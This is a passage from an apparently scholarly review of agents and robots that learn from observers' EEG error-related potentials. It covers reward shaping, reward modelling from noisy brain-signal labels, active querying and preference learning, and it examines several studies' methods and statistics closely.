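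An engineer could build a potential function from ErrPs, for instance by giving a low value to squares where the decoder often detects an error when the agent arrives. Because potential-based shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged, it can speed up learning of a task that has already been specified, but it cannot specify the task. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* notes that episodes ending in death and episodes ending at the goal receive the same total shaping reward, so only the task reward distinguishes them. The robot arm had no task reward, so potential-based shaping would have made every policy equally good, and the volunteers could not have taught the arm where to go.

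An ErrP is a reaction to an action in a state, so a potential that depends only on the state does not match the signal. According to *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020), a potential Φ(s, a) that also depends on the action changes the learned values by different amounts for different actions. The agent then has to add Φ(s, a) back before it picks the action with the highest value. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) reviews a method for converting any reward into potential-based form and later work showing that the conversion can change the optimal policy. That later work proposes a simpler method that shrinks the extra reward to zero during training, so the agent finishes training on the task reward alone.

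### From two verdicts to a preference

Christiano and colleagues' reward model learns from comparisons. Poole and Lee note that such comparisons need not be between clips, since people can also compare two states or two actions. This suggests a way of feeding ErrPs into the same machinery. The person watches two moves from the same position, at different times, and the software treats the move without an alarm as the preferred one. If one move is wrong and the other right, and decoding mistakes are independent, the Maze rates give three outcomes:

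| Verdicts | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm for the wrong move only (correct order) | 0.73 × 0.70 | 51% |
| Alarm for the right move only (reverse order) | 0.27 × 0.30 | 8% |
| Alarm for both or neither (tie) | 0.73 × 0.30 + 0.27 × 0.70 | 41% |

Without the ties, 86% of the comparisons are correct. In the Bradley–Terry formula, these odds of 51 to 8 correspond to a reward gap of about 1.8 between the two moves. The gap would be 3.1 for the person with the clearest signals and 0.6 for the person with the least clear signals. A reward model would therefore learn that the first person considers the same mistake almost five times as bad as the second does, even though the only difference is how well the decoder works for each of them.

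If both moves are right, neither should be preferred, but the decoder still flags exactly one of them in 42% of cases. Over many pairs, these false preferences cancel if both moves trigger false alarms equally often. If one move looks odd and triggers more, the model learns a lasting preference against it, even though the person may have been surprised by the move without minding it.

Comparing the two probabilities instead of the two verdicts would get rid of the ties. The decoder trained on Catch and tested on Maze has an AUC of 0.81, so comparing its probabilities would give the correct order about 81% of the time. Comparing verdicts, with a coin toss to settle each tie, gives the correct order about 72% of the time. The two figures come from different groups of people, but they suggest that thresholding discards useful information.

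### Learning a reward before training starts

If each decoded error is turned directly into a penalty, a person has to watch the agent for as long as it trains. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Human Feedback* (2020), an early version of Xu and colleagues' work, proposed instead collecting the feedback before training and fitting a reward model to it, which then replaces the person. *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control* (2026) takes a similar approach to driving, with a model that predicts the brain's response from images of the scene.

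Xu and colleagues begin by generating games for the person to watch. They wanted complete games, because the EEG experiment required coherent play from beginning to end. The games also had to cover much of the maze without straying too far from good play. Random moves would fail on the last count, and nobody was supposed to know the best route. They used *Monte Carlo tree search*, which plays game after game and records how well each move has turned out so far. In state s it picks the action a with the largest value of

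Q(s, a) + c √( log N(s) / N(s, a) )

Here Q(s, a) is the average result after taking action a in state s, with 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. N(s) counts the visits to the state, and N(s, a) counts how often the search has tried the action there. The square root is large for actions the search has rarely tried, so it keeps exploring. In this formula c is the weight on exploration, not a penalty, and the study used 0.5. The person watched only the first 10 or 20 games, and the decoder labelled every move in them.

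The next step is a model of the observer. Xu and colleagues assume that the person has a policy of their own in mind and judges the agent by it. They describe this policy with a *soft-Q* model, a neural network that gives every action a value Q(s, a). The probability that the observer would choose a is

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) / α) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′) / α)

where the sum runs over all available actions a′. With two actions and α at 1 this is the Bradley–Terry formula again. A smaller α makes the imagined observer more decisive. Training adjusts the network so that π is high for moves without an alarm and low for moves with one:

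J = Σ [ π(a | s) for each move without an alarm, 1 − π(a | s) for each move with one ]

The paper describes this as maximising a log-likelihood, but the printed objective has no logarithm, which matters when labels are noisy. Suppose the model gives a good move a probability of 99% and the decoder raises a false alarm. Under the printed objective, the move's score falls from 0.99 to 0.01, and no single label can lower a score by more than 1. With a logarithm, the score would fall by about 4.6, and by more if the model were more certain, so one false alarm could outweigh several correct labels.

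The model also treats the absence of an ErrP as if the person had chosen the move, although ErrPs register mistakes rather than preferences. In a maze, two moves are often equally good, and neither would produce an ErrP. But the probabilities in π must add up to 1, so the model can't give both moves a probability near 1.

The values Q(s, a) are not yet rewards, because each also includes what the observer expects to happen later. To obtain a reward for one move, the method subtracts the discounted value of the best action in the next state. On its own this gave an unsteady reward, since a few hundred labels leave gaps in the maze and some labels are wrong. Xu and colleagues therefore add a *baseline function* t(s), which depends only on the state:

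r = Q(s, a) + t(s) − γ max [Q(s′, a′) + t(s′)]

The baseline is trained to keep r close to zero, both on the labelled moves and on random moves that nobody watched. Although unlabelled, the random moves show which squares lead to which.

It may look as if the baseline could distort what the person taught. It can't, and the reason is the same cancellation as in potential-based shaping. Write V(s) for the largest value of Q(s, a) + t(s) in state s. Then

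r = [Q(s, a) + t(s) − V(s)] + [V(s) − γV(s′)]

The second bracket is a shaping reward with the potential −V, so it adds the same total to every route if V is zero at the end of the episode. In the first bracket, t(s) cancels because V(s) also contains it. The remainder is zero for the action that the modelled observer rates highest and negative for every other action, so the agent gains nothing by moving back and forth.

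Finally, the agent trains on the task reward plus β times r, and β shrinks with the number n of episodes played:

β = 3e^(−n/80)

At first the learned reward counts three times as much as the task reward. After about 88 episodes the two have equal weight, and after 400 the learned reward has only 2% of the weight. Much like the fading-out described above, this limits the effect of wrong labels, which can mislead the agent early on but have almost no influence on what it finally learns.

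### How well the learned reward worked

Xu and colleagues tested the method on Maze, where the only task reward was for winning or losing. They measured how many episodes the agent needed before it won 32 games in a row. With labels from five people, each on 20 games, training was 2.25 times as fast as without human feedback. With 10 games each, it was about twice as fast.

| Feedback design | Moves that needed a verdict (average of five people) | Viewing time at 1.5 seconds per move |
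|---|---|---|
| Full access: penalty during training | 2,070 | 52 minutes |
| Reward model fitted beforehand | 506 | 13 minutes |

The paper presents full access as the benchmark for the fastest possible learning because it uses the most feedback, but the agent learned faster from the reward model, which used a quarter of the labels. One likely reason is that a false alarm under full access directly penalises the agent's latest move, while the reward model weighs each label against the others and its influence later fades.

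These results are better evidence about the algorithm than about live training. Each learning curve averages ten runs, and each person would have had to watch for more than eight hours to complete ten full-access runs. The recording sessions lasted less than 15 minutes per game, so most of the verdicts in those runs must have come from EEG recorded earlier or from a simulation based on it. There is also no control in which the agent received the reward model with scrambled labels, which would have shown how much of the gain came from the brain signals.

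Xu and colleagues tested which parts of the method mattered by removing them one at a time, using the labels of two people whose decoders had accuracies of 0.71 and 0.78. Removing the baseline function slowed learning in every case, and removing the decaying weight made training much less stable. They also replaced the model of the observer with an ordinary neural network that generalised the yes-or-no labels to other squares. This did worse for both people, and its advantage over no feedback shrank as the labels got noisier. All three results fit the idea that handling wrong labels is the main difficulty, although the evidence is limited to two people and one maze.

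### Asking only when the agent is unsure

Akinola and colleagues keep the verdicts out of the reward and instead use them as training labels for a small network that predicts whether the person would approve of an action. This network controls a simulated robot in 80% of episodes at the start of training, and its share falls to zero by the halfway point. The robot therefore reaches the goal much more often than it would by chance, but it learns only from the task's own sparse reward. Wrong labels can slow learning, but they can't cause the robot to be rewarded for a wrong action. In tests with simulated feedback, verdicts that were right only 60% of the time sped up learning about as much as a carefully designed reward.

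This design still required a label for every move while the network was learning. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Maximizing BCI Human Feedback using Active Learning*, dropped that requirement for a harder task, in which a simulated robot arm had to reach around an obstacle. The workspace had 4,851 positions with six possible moves from each, and the person could give at most 1,000 labels, so most moves would never be viewed once, let alone nine times.

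In their version, the network outputs two amounts of evidence for each action, g that it is good and b that it is bad. From these the software computes

probability that the action is good = (g + 1) / (g + b + 2)

confidence = (g + b) / (g + b + 2)

With no evidence, the probability is 50% and the confidence is 0%. If g is 3 and b is 1, both are 67%. If g and b are both 10, the probability is 50% but the confidence is 91%. In that last case, another verdict on the same action would teach the network little. The robot slows down and asks the person to judge a move only when its confidence is below a threshold of 40% or 50%. Otherwise it moves at full speed.

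Wang and colleagues explain the benefit of requesting labels only for uncertain moves with a robot that has learned to approach an obstacle but not to get past it. Because every collision sends the robot back to the start, labeling every move would put most of the labels on the approach, which it has already learned, and wrong labels there can undo that learning. Labeling only uncertain moves may also mean that a larger share of the detected errors is real, because these moves are wrong more often than high-confidence ones.

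They also keep a second store, the *purified buffer*, only for labels that match a prediction the network is reasonably confident in. Each round of training draws on both stores. In simulations, 80% of the labels in the purified buffer were correct when 60% of all labels were, and 88% were correct when 70% of all labels were. The filter can catch only inconsistent mistakes. If the decoder misreads the same action every time, the network becomes confident in the wrong answer, and the misread labels enter the purified buffer.

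Active questions and the purified buffer both helped in the simulations. When 60% of the labels were correct, removing the active questions lowered the performance of the policy learned from feedback by 55%, and removing the buffer lowered it by 23%. When 70% were correct, the drops were 43% and 40%, respectively.

Six people then trained the simulated arm with their EEG, in 30 one-minute sessions each. For four of them, the resulting policy helped the arm learn to reach the goal. For the other two, the decoder was right only about 51% of the time, and the arm learned nothing useful from them. Wang and colleagues did not repeat the comparison between selective and constant questions with real EEG, so the size of the saving with people is unknown. A robot that slows down only for doubtful moves might also warn the person that a mistake is coming, which could change the response the decoder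 has to detect.

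## Have agents learned from the brain signals of people watching them?

They have, though on small tasks and with few people. The strongest evidence comes from *live* experiments, in which a person watches the agent while it learns and the decoder's output after each move is used immediately as feedback. This evidence is stronger because whatever the decoder detects is at least a reaction to what that agent has just done. The robot arm that found positions on a panel learned this way.

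A *replay study* trains the agent with EEG recorded earlier, from people who were watching something else. A simulated agent can then learn for hundreds of thousands of steps without tiring anyone. But the recorded people were not reacting to the agent, so the researchers have to decide which stretch of EEG to pair with each move, and the value of the result depends on that pairing. Work on learning is scarce, and Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues note that fewer studies aim to reduce future mistakes than to correct present ones.

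### A robot that learned its user's gestures

In 2017, Kim and colleagues had people make one of three hand gestures in front of a motion sensor, and a robot arm responded by moving left, right or forward. The robot had to learn which movement matched each gesture. It received four measurements, three for the direction the palm faced and one for how far the hand was closed, but not the name of the gesture. The experiment was live, but the person was giving commands as well as watching. An ErrP after a wrong movement was therefore an interaction ErrP, which is usually easier to decode.

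The learning method was a *contextual bandit*, a form of reinforcement learning in which every episode consists of a single action, so the agent never has to work out which of many earlier moves led to a result. For each action a, the software estimates the reward û(a) that it can expect given the current hand measurements, plus a margin of uncertainty c(a) that shrinks as it gains experience with that action. It picks the action with the largest

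û(a) + c(a)

The reward was 1 if the decoder found no ErrP and 0 if it found one. The robot could choose an action because the action had done well or because it had rarely been tried.

The real arm took 1.5 to 2 seconds to complete a movement, and it was unclear when a person would recognise the movement as wrong. Kim and colleagues therefore ran the decoder on two 700-millisecond windows, one starting 100 milliseconds before the movement and the other at its onset, and rewarded the robot only if neither contained an ErrP. The windows overlap almost completely, so the second is a weak check on the first, but requiring both to be clear does reduce missed errors, though it increases false alarms. This trade-off suits the robot because a missed error rewards a wrong pairing of gesture and movement, while a false alarm only withholds a reward from a right one. For one person in the simulated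 version, the decoder raised false alarms on 27% of the correct movements, and the robot still made only six mistakes in 90.

Seven people took part in the simulated version, in which the robot's movements appeared as short videos. The decoder reached a *balanced accuracy* of 91%, the average of its sensitivity and the share of correct movements that it left unflagged. The robot got between 5 and 19 of 90 movements wrong, with an average of 9.6. Choosing at random among three movements would have produced about 60 errors. Errors became rarer in the second half of the session, with a p-value just under 0.016. That is the lowest value the test can give with seven people, so the number of errors must have fallen for all seven.

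Nine people took part in the experiment with the real arm, but Kim and colleagues excluded one because of a loose cable and another because the electrode cap had slipped. For the remaining seven, the decoder's balanced accuracy was 90%, and the robot made 4 to 7 mistakes in 60 movements, compared with about 40 expected from guessing. The accuracy figure rests on very few events, because the robot made only 34 mistakes in total. The decoder detected 28 of them. It missed three of six for one person, three of seven for another and none for the other five.

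Kim and colleagues also pretrained the algorithm before each person began, using three examples of each gesture from somebody else and perfect simulated feedback. They did not test a pretrained robot without EEG feedback, so it is hard to say how much of the good performance came from the ErrPs. Errors fell during the session, which suggests that the ErrPs contributed, but the algorithm also experiments less as its uncertainty shrinks, and that alone would prevent some mistakes. One person taught the robot from scratch, and learning was stable then too, with a balanced accuracy of 85%.

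*Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration* describes three further experiments with online decoding. In the first, Kim's group later let people introduce new gestures while the robot was learning. ErrPs were detected with about 87% accuracy, and the robot learned better from people whose ErrPs were easier to detect. In the second, another group trained a robot arm to reach a target along a single line. The decoder was right only about 60% of the time, and learning settled after about nine rounds. In the third, a person had to guess from a humanoid robot's gaze which of three objects it had chosen. Correct guesses rose from chance level (33%) to between 70% and 90% within 10 to 40 trials. But the person was learning to read the robot's gaze while the robot was learning to make it clearer, so the robot's learning doesn't account for all of the improvement.

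### Why a weak decoder can still be a useful guide

Akinola and colleagues tried a task with far more situations than the nine pairings of three gestures and three movements. A simulated wheeled robot had to cross a cluttered area of 11 by 12 metres without hitting anything. It could go forward 30 centimetres or turn 30 degrees to either side, and it sensed its surroundings with ten laser beams. The quickest route took 17 to 19 moves.

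The task reward was 100 for reaching the goal, −100 for a collision and −1 for any other move. With this reward alone, the robot did not learn the task. It hardly ever reached the goal by chance, and until it did, the reward did little to favor avoiding obstacles. If future rewards count in full, avoiding every obstacle until the 120-move limit gives a total of −120, while crashing on the first move gives −100.

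Seven people watched the robot and gave feedback through their brain signals. After a 20-minute calibration session and a five-minute test of the decoder, each person watched for 25 minutes as the robot moved every 1.5 seconds, which produced 1,000 verdicts per person. During this live stage, a network learned from the verdicts to predict the person's approval while also steering the robot. The network then guided reinforcement learning with nobody watching.

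The decoders were poor. For five people, they were right 60% to 67% of the time, and the robot learned to reach the goal with their feedback. Akinola and colleagues report that it did better than a robot with only the sparse reward and one with a hand-designed reward, which added penalties for being far from the goal and for facing away from it. For the other two people, the decoders were right 56% and 57% of the time, and the robot learned nothing useful.

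Accuracy of 60% can be enough for two reasons. The network pools verdicts from similar situations, so random mistakes partly cancel. The resulting guide can also be poor, as long as it reaches the goal often enough for the agent to learn from the task reward.

A rough model shows how the two steps combine. It assumes that the route consists of 18 decisions, that one wrong decision ruins the attempt, and that the network settles each decision by the majority of 25 independent verdicts. If the verdicts are right 60% of the time, the majority is right 85% of the time, and the guide gets through all 18 decisions about once in 20 attempts. A robot choosing at random among three moves would succeed about once in 390 million attempts. The real robot can recover from a wrong turn, so all these odds are too pessimistic, but the comparison holds. If the verdicts are right only 56% of the time, the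 majority is right 73% of the time, and the guide succeeds about once in 300 attempts. A four-point drop in the decoder's accuracy therefore makes the guide succeed about fifteen times less often, which may be why the two weakest decoders failed outright.

The boundary between 57% and 60% is still unreliable, because a five-minute test at this pace covers only about 200 moves, which gives each person's accuracy a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. The published learning curves also include only the five people whose feedback worked, rather than averaging over all seven.

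The two failures serve as a rough control. Those two people watched the same robot for the same length of time, and the software processed their EEG in the same way. If any guidance at all had been enough to get the robot moving, theirs would have worked too.

### The robot-arm results of 2025

Kim, Shin and Lee at Korea University tried a much harder task, in which a simulated robot arm had to pick up a red can and carry it to a marked spot without touching a lemon, a cereal box, a bottle or a loaf of bread. The arm moves continuously, so there is no short list of actions for a person to judge. The researchers compared three rewards. The sparse reward covered only success and collisions. The dense reward also covered how closely the arm followed the best path. The third added the decoder's output to the sparse reward, as 1 minus the probability of an ErrP. Training lasted 150,000 steps.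 The following table gives the share of attempts that succeeded, with the reported spread.

| Reward | First third of training | Middle third | Last third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.01 ± 0.05 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
| Sparse plus EEG | 0.02 ± 0.12 | 0.17 ± 0.30 | 0.39 ± 0.39 |
| Dense, designed by hand | 0.06 ± 0.18 | 0.25 ± 0.41 | 0.54 ± 0.45 |

The EEG reward produced a success rate of 0.39, well below the dense reward's 0.54. Kim, Shin and Lee call the two rewards comparable, but the spreads are too wide to establish whether they are equal or different. The EEG reward's advantage over the sparse reward is much clearer, since the agent trained on the sparse reward almost never succeeded.

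In November, Kim, Shin and Jang reported 250,000 steps of training on a similar task. They used 0.5 minus the probability of an ErrP as a feedback term and varied its weight.

| Weight of the EEG reward | Success rate | Average collisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (sparse reward only) | 0.22 ± 0.38 | 2.54 ± 9.49 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 ± 0.43 | 2.98 ± 9.91 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 ± 0.43 | 3.74 ± 15.79 |
| 0.3 | 0.37 ± 0.45 | 2.41 ± 9.03 |
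| 0.4 | 0.26 ± 0.42 | 3.40 ± 15.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 ± 0.32 | 1.86 ± 15.17 |

This time the sparse agent sometimes succeeded without EEG feedback, so the feedback had less to add. Success rates varied almost as much as possible between trained arms. At a weight of 0.3, the average was 0.37 and the standard deviation was 0.45. The largest possible standard deviation for that average is √(0.37 × 0.63), or 0.48, and results get near that limit only when almost every value is close to 0 or 1. Most trained arms therefore either succeeded nearly every time or failed nearly every time.

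The difference between 0.37 and 0.22 could be due to chance, depending on how many training runs are behind each figure. Kim, Shin and Jang evaluated the weight of 0.3 with the decoders of twelve people, using five runs for each decoder. The sparse agent needs no decoder, so its figure may come from only five runs. In that case its standard error is 0.17, which is larger than the difference. If both figures came from 60 runs, the difference would be about two standard errors, but it would still overstate the benefit of the EEG because 0.3 was the best of five weights. Kim, Shin and Jang also conclude that small to moderate weights reduced collisions, but at 0.1 and 0.2 the arm collided more often than with the sparse reward.

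The two papers report different effects of heavy weighting. In the July paper, the heaviest weight tried, 0.7, gave the fastest learning and the highest final returns, while 0.1 gave only slow progress. In the November paper, performance flattened or declined at weights of 0.4 and above, and 0.5 did worse than no EEG. Kim, Shin and Jang attribute the decline to a large weight amplifying the noise in the signal, which is plausible but should have applied to the July results as well. They cite the July paper without mentioning the discrepancy. Kim repeats the July result, with the same figures, in her master's thesis, *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025).

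### What the people were really watching

The EEG came from a public dataset that Ehrlich and Cheng (2018) had recorded for another purpose, in *A Feasibility Study for Validating Robot Actions Using EEG-Based Error-Related Potentials*, so the volunteers never saw the simulated arm. A white square appeared on the left, on the right or at the top of a screen, and the volunteer pressed the matching arrow key as fast as possible. A small humanoid robot in front of the screen then turned its head. It turned the wrong way 20% of the time in half of the blocks and 50% of the time in the other half. The volunteers also did the same task with a cursor in place of the robot. Ehrlich and Cheng recorded thirteen people and analysed eleven, while the Korea University studies use data from twelve.

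Ehrlich and Cheng's decoder was right 69.0% of the time with the robot, compared with 90.6% with the cursor. About 35% of the trials were errors. The decoder detected 66% of them with the robot and mistook 29% of the correct head turns for errors, so the signal was weak. When they trained the decoder on the cursor and tested it on the robot, it detected only 35% of the errors. They advise against moving a decoder to a new task without recalibrating it.

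Kim, Shin and Lee report higher accuracies for most people, typically between 70% and 90%. This may partly reflect the brain's response to coloured frames shown in the original experiment. The robot's head stopped moving after 130 milliseconds, and 200 milliseconds later a frame appeared around the target, green if the robot had been right and red if it had been wrong. Ehrlich and Cheng's decoder had little time to pick up a response to the frame because it used the EEG only up to 600 milliseconds after the head began to turn. Kim, Shin and Lee used two-second epochs, so their decoder may have learned to distinguish the response to red from the response to green, although the simulated arm shows no coloured frames.

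The decoder never handled a new task, because during the arm's training it was still reading reactions to the humanoid robot. Its accuracy there doesn't show how well it would read someone watching the arm. The July paper also has no basis for its claim that the arm came to follow people's unspoken preferences about how much room to leave around obstacles, because the volunteers had been watching the humanoid robot's head turn left, right or up.

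### Which brain signal went with which movement?

A replayed brain signal can teach an agent only if it depends on what the agent does. Xu and colleagues' maze makes this possible because people had watched the same game, and each recorded epoch belongs to a particular move from a particular square. The software can look up a recorded reaction whenever the agent makes that move. Recorded reactions to head turns include no match for an arm that passes too close to a cereal box, so the researchers need another rule for choosing which signal to replay.

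None of the three texts explains why a particular EEG epoch should follow a particular movement. The July paper and the thesis both state, in the same sentence, that the EEG was "replayed from an offline dataset" and that a buffer fed "time-aligned epochs" to the decoder, but they do not explain what the epochs were aligned with. According to the November paper, the epochs "are streamed sequentially" through the decoder, which makes the outputs "temporally aligned". This describes only when each epoch arrived.

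The software may have played the epochs in a fixed order, whatever the arm was doing. With the rates that Ehrlich and Cheng report, the decoder would then flag about 42% of both right and wrong movements, so the average reward would be the same for each. Such a reward would carry no human judgement of the agent's actions, and a random number generator would work as well.

Alternatively, the software may first have used a rule to decide whether the arm's movement was wrong, for instance by comparing it with the best path, and then picked an epoch that had followed an error or a correct head turn to match. The gap would then be real, and the arm could learn from it. But the judgement would come from the rule, and the EEG would only add realistic errors to it. The experiment would therefore test how much decoding noise an arm can tolerate, which is useful to know, but it would not show that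 an arm can learn from a human observer. Akinola and colleagues ran a similar test when they simulated feedback of varying accuracy before they brought in any people.

The published results don't settle which of these happened. Pure noise should get more harmful as its weight grows, which fits the November results. A noisy but informative reward could well help more with a larger weight, which fits the July results and would also explain why the arm succeeded 39% of the time, whereas training with the sparse reward failed. The two papers may have matched epochs to movements differently, but that is a guess. Retraining the arm with the same epochs in scrambled order would be a simple control. If the arm still learned as well, the reactions in the EEG could not be what taught it. None of the three texts reports such a test.

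Repeating the experiment with a person watching the arm would take too long. At one two-second epoch per step, 150,000 steps would take 83 hours for one training run, and the July paper has five runs for each of twelve people. A live test would have to use far fewer verdicts, as Akinola and colleagues did with 1,000. It would also first need a way to divide the arm's continuous motion into movements that a person can see and judge.

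## Can the signal show what a person prefers, as well as what is wrong?

An ErrP can show part of what a person prefers if the person already has a standard for the agent to meet. In most experiments, the task sets that standard. Moving a cart away from a falling egg is a mistake no matter who is watching, so an ErrP shows only that the person noticed it. In a few experiments, the right action depended on the person.

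### When only the person knows the goal

In the 2010 robot experiment by Iturrate, Montesano and Minguez, two people each picked one of five positions as the target, and a virtual robot had to find out which. One person picked a position next to the centre and the other picked the far left. Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues report that the robot settled on the right target in 92% of runs for the first person and about 75% for the second. The gap may be due to the decoder's training, in which the target was the central position.

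The same group also had four people watch a cursor on a grid of 25 squares. The software computed the best route to every square beforehand, so it only had to infer which square the person had in mind. With the average rates from Maze, a sensitivity of 0.73 and a false-alarm rate of 0.30, an ErrP reported after a move makes the squares the cursor moved away from 0.73/0.30, or about 2.4, times as likely as before relative to those it approached. If the decoder reports no ErrP, the squares it approached become 0.70/0.27, or about 2.6, times as likely relative to the others. After a dozen moves in various directions, these factors can single out one square even though many of the decoder's outputs are wrong. The cursor reached freely chosen squares in about 21 steps and squares set by the researchers in about 25, while random movement would have taken 150.

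A later version used the list of possible targets to avoid calibration. Each candidate target implies its own set of labels for the recorded epochs, and the software favours the target whose labels fit the EEG best. In a comparison based on eight people, this version reached an average of 6.9 correct targets and 1.5 wrong ones, compared with 4.0 correct and 0.1 wrong with ordinary calibration.

In these experiments the person chose the goal, but every move was then either right or wrong for that goal. Finding out which of two acceptable behaviours a person prefers is harder.

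### Replacing the click

Luo, Fan and colleagues (2018), in *Deep reinforcement learning from error-related potentials via an EEG-based brain-computer interface*, aimed to replace preferences given by clicking with ErrPs. They considered the usual way of collecting preferences too slow and disruptive for a robot that has to learn in real time. Twelve people watched a machine choose at random between two objects, then selected the behaviour they preferred. The machine's choice should have triggered an ErrP if it differed from theirs.

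This design uses error signals to detect preferences. Someone who has a favourite will see it as a mistake when the machine chooses the other option, and with only two options, rejecting one identifies the other as preferred. The person still has to compare the options and decide before the machine chooses, so the brain signal only saves them the click.

The decoder, a neural network, had an average accuracy of 67.49% and an AUC of 0.639. When both outcomes are equally common, an AUC of 0.639 usually goes with an accuracy of at most 64%, so part of the decoder's accuracy may have come from favouring the more common outcome. Even at 67.49%, if mistakes are independent, it would take about 20 verdicts on the same pair for the majority to be right 95% of the time. Christiano and colleagues assumed that a single click is right 95% of the time when one clip is clearly better.

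Luo and colleagues used the decoded signals to train a reward model, which then guided four simulated robots (Cheetah, Reacher, Hopper and Ant). Three people provided the signals for each robot. The researchers reported an average improvement in efficiency of 15.21%, with "acceptable rewards". They do not specify in the abstract what the improvement was measured against, or whether efficiency means time, number of judgements or something else. Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues do not identify a baseline in their review either, and they say it is unclear how the comparisons were made.

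According to the review, the robots earned less reward than robots trained on what Luo and colleagues called human and synthetic queries, for every person and every robot. "Synthetic" probably means what it does in Christiano and colleagues' work, where a program computes the answers from the task's true reward. One guess is that the brain signals gave quicker but worse answers, which would be consistent with both the gain in efficiency and the lower rewards. Luo and colleagues say that more trials improved the results. For now, the 15.21% is not evidence that brain signals work better than clicks.

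### How close may the arm pass?

A robot can avoid obstacles without human help, but people differ in how much room they want it to leave. In *Customizing skills for assistive robotic manipulators*, Batzianoulis, Iwane and colleagues (2021) tried to learn each person's preference from ErrPs. Their participants watched the arm that was learning, unlike the volunteers in the Korea University studies.

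Eight people used a joystick to send a real robot arm back and forth across a table with a wine glass in the middle. They chose only the direction, and the arm found its own way past the glass. Two settings shaped its path: a safety margin and the strength of its reaction to the obstacle. In the calibration phase of about 400 passes, the software chose both settings at random, so some paths went very close to the glass and a few hit it. When people felt a collision was likely, they let go of the joystick, and the arm immediately swung further away. They did this on about a quarter of the passes.

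The decoder learned to distinguish the half-second after a release from a half-second of undisturbed movement. During the learning phase, it was right 83% of the time when applied only to those half-second windows and 70% of the time when scanning the whole movement. These figures include five more people from a second experiment.

To get from these verdicts to a margin, Batzianoulis and colleagues used *inverse reinforcement learning*. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that earns a known reward. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from examples of behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain them. The examples usually come from an expert, but here they came from the robot itself and some were bad. The software therefore gave each path i a weight

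wᵢ = 1 − pᵢ

where pᵢ is the decoder's probability of an ErrP. It then chose the reward function that maximised

L = Σ wᵢLᵢ

where Lᵢ measures how well the reward function explains path i. The function combined three bell-shaped curves of different widths, all centred on the glass. Together they could form a ring of high reward at the distance of the paths with large weights. In the last step, the software searched for the two settings that would produce a path with a reward close to the learned one.

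A weighted average gives a rough idea of the effect. Suppose the arm passes the glass at 5, 10 and 15 centimetres, and these paths get weights of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.8. The plain average distance is 10 centimetres, and the weighted average is 11.6. One misread path changes the result only moderately if the others agree. In one case in the experiment, the decoder gave a weight of 0.84 to a path the person had corrected, but the new path stayed close to two the person had accepted.

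In the second experiment, five other people had the arm pick up objects and move them among four places, with obstacles in between. The software learned eight kinds of movement for each person, starting from three examples of each kind. In both experiments, people had to correct the arm much less often after the software had learned.

| Task | Corrections with random settings | Corrections with learned settings |
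|---|---|---|
| Passing a wine glass (8 people) | 60 of 224 passes (27%) | 9 of 336 passes (2.7%) |
| Moving objects among four places (5 people) | 41 of 192 movements (21%) | 24 of 320 movements (7.5%) |

The fall is large, but a comparison with random settings can't show how much of it came from the brain signals, because combining several random paths would avoid the extremes even if all the weights were equal. Repeating the training with scrambled weights would separate the effect of the signals from the effect of combining paths. People with less accurate decoders corrected the arm more often (a correlation of −0.66 across all 13), which is some indirect evidence that the signals mattered. However, that figure pools both experiments, and the harder task could have made decoding worse and corrections more frequent.

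The arm learned different paths for different people. One person's final paths passed closer to the glass than another's, and both people's paths were consistent across four rounds of training. The learned settings were generally more like those the same person had accepted during calibration than like those they had corrected. A stricter test would have people judge paths the arm had learned from someone else.

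The joystick makes the results harder to interpret, because the decoder was trained on moments when a hand had just moved. In a control experiment, people watched while an operator held the joystick without letting go, even if the arm hit the obstacle. The average response to a bad path did not differ significantly from the response with the joystick, and the two waveforms correlated at 0.87. This suggests that the hand movement did not produce the response. But Batzianoulis and colleagues did not repeat the learning experiment without a joystick, and releasing the joystick also changed the path the software learned from.

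The arm probably learned the closest distance people would accept, rather than the distance they liked best. People let go when they expected a collision, and the paths they corrected were on average closer to the glass. The decoder was therefore trained on paths that were too close, and had little chance to learn to recognise reactions to unnecessarily wide detours. If two people both accept any distance above 8 centimetres, but one likes 10 best and the other likes 20 best, they would let go on the same passes. The distance the arm settles on would then depend partly on which acceptable paths it happened to try.

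The weights might contain finer information, since the decoder gives a probability rather than a yes or no. In one set of five paths that a person had left uncorrected, the weights still differed, which Batzianoulis and colleagues take as a sign that the person judged some paths better than others. But two of those weights were below 0.4, which they attribute to probable false alarms. Without another source of information, nobody can tell which differences reflect the person's opinion and which are decoding noise.

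### How much help can an avatar give?

Iwane, Porssut and colleagues (2024), in *Customizing the human-avatar mapping based on EEG error related potentials*, looked for a similar limit in virtual reality. The 37 participants wore a headset and saw an avatar in place of their own body. As they reached for a moving target, the software pulled the avatar's hand towards it. At the point where the pull was strongest,

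distance from avatar's hand to target = distance from real hand to target / (1 + G)

where G is the *gain*. A gain of 1 halves the distance, and a gain of 10 reduces it to one eleventh. The software could choose among 17 gains from 0 to 10.

A moderate pull makes the target easier to reach. If the pull is too strong, people can lose the sense that the avatar's body is their own or that they control it. Iwane and colleagues call this a *break in embodiment*, and they expected an ErrP when people noticed too much help. After each reach, people also answered yes or no to two statements, one that the virtual body had moved exactly like them and one that it had felt like their own.

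Iwane and colleagues trained a personal decoder for each of 26 people, using 300 trials per person, a third of them with distortion. The other 11 people used a decoder trained only on data from the first 26. A reinforcement learning algorithm then used the decoder's output to adjust the gain during the task. The researchers report that the system could predict breaks in embodiment and adapt the avatar to prevent them, and that the shared decoder also worked for the new users. Xu and colleagues' transfer test changed only the game, so this study tests more directly whether people can do without personal calibration.

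A person can notice the help and still want it. Iwane and colleagues cite earlier work in which people tolerated and even preferred a distorted avatar when it helped them with a complex movement. Such a person might produce an ErrP because the hand moved oddly, but still want the gain unchanged. If the algorithm lowered the gain, it would remove help the person valued. The two statements would not reveal this, because neither is about whether the person wants more or less help.

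### A wrong goal or an unexpected route

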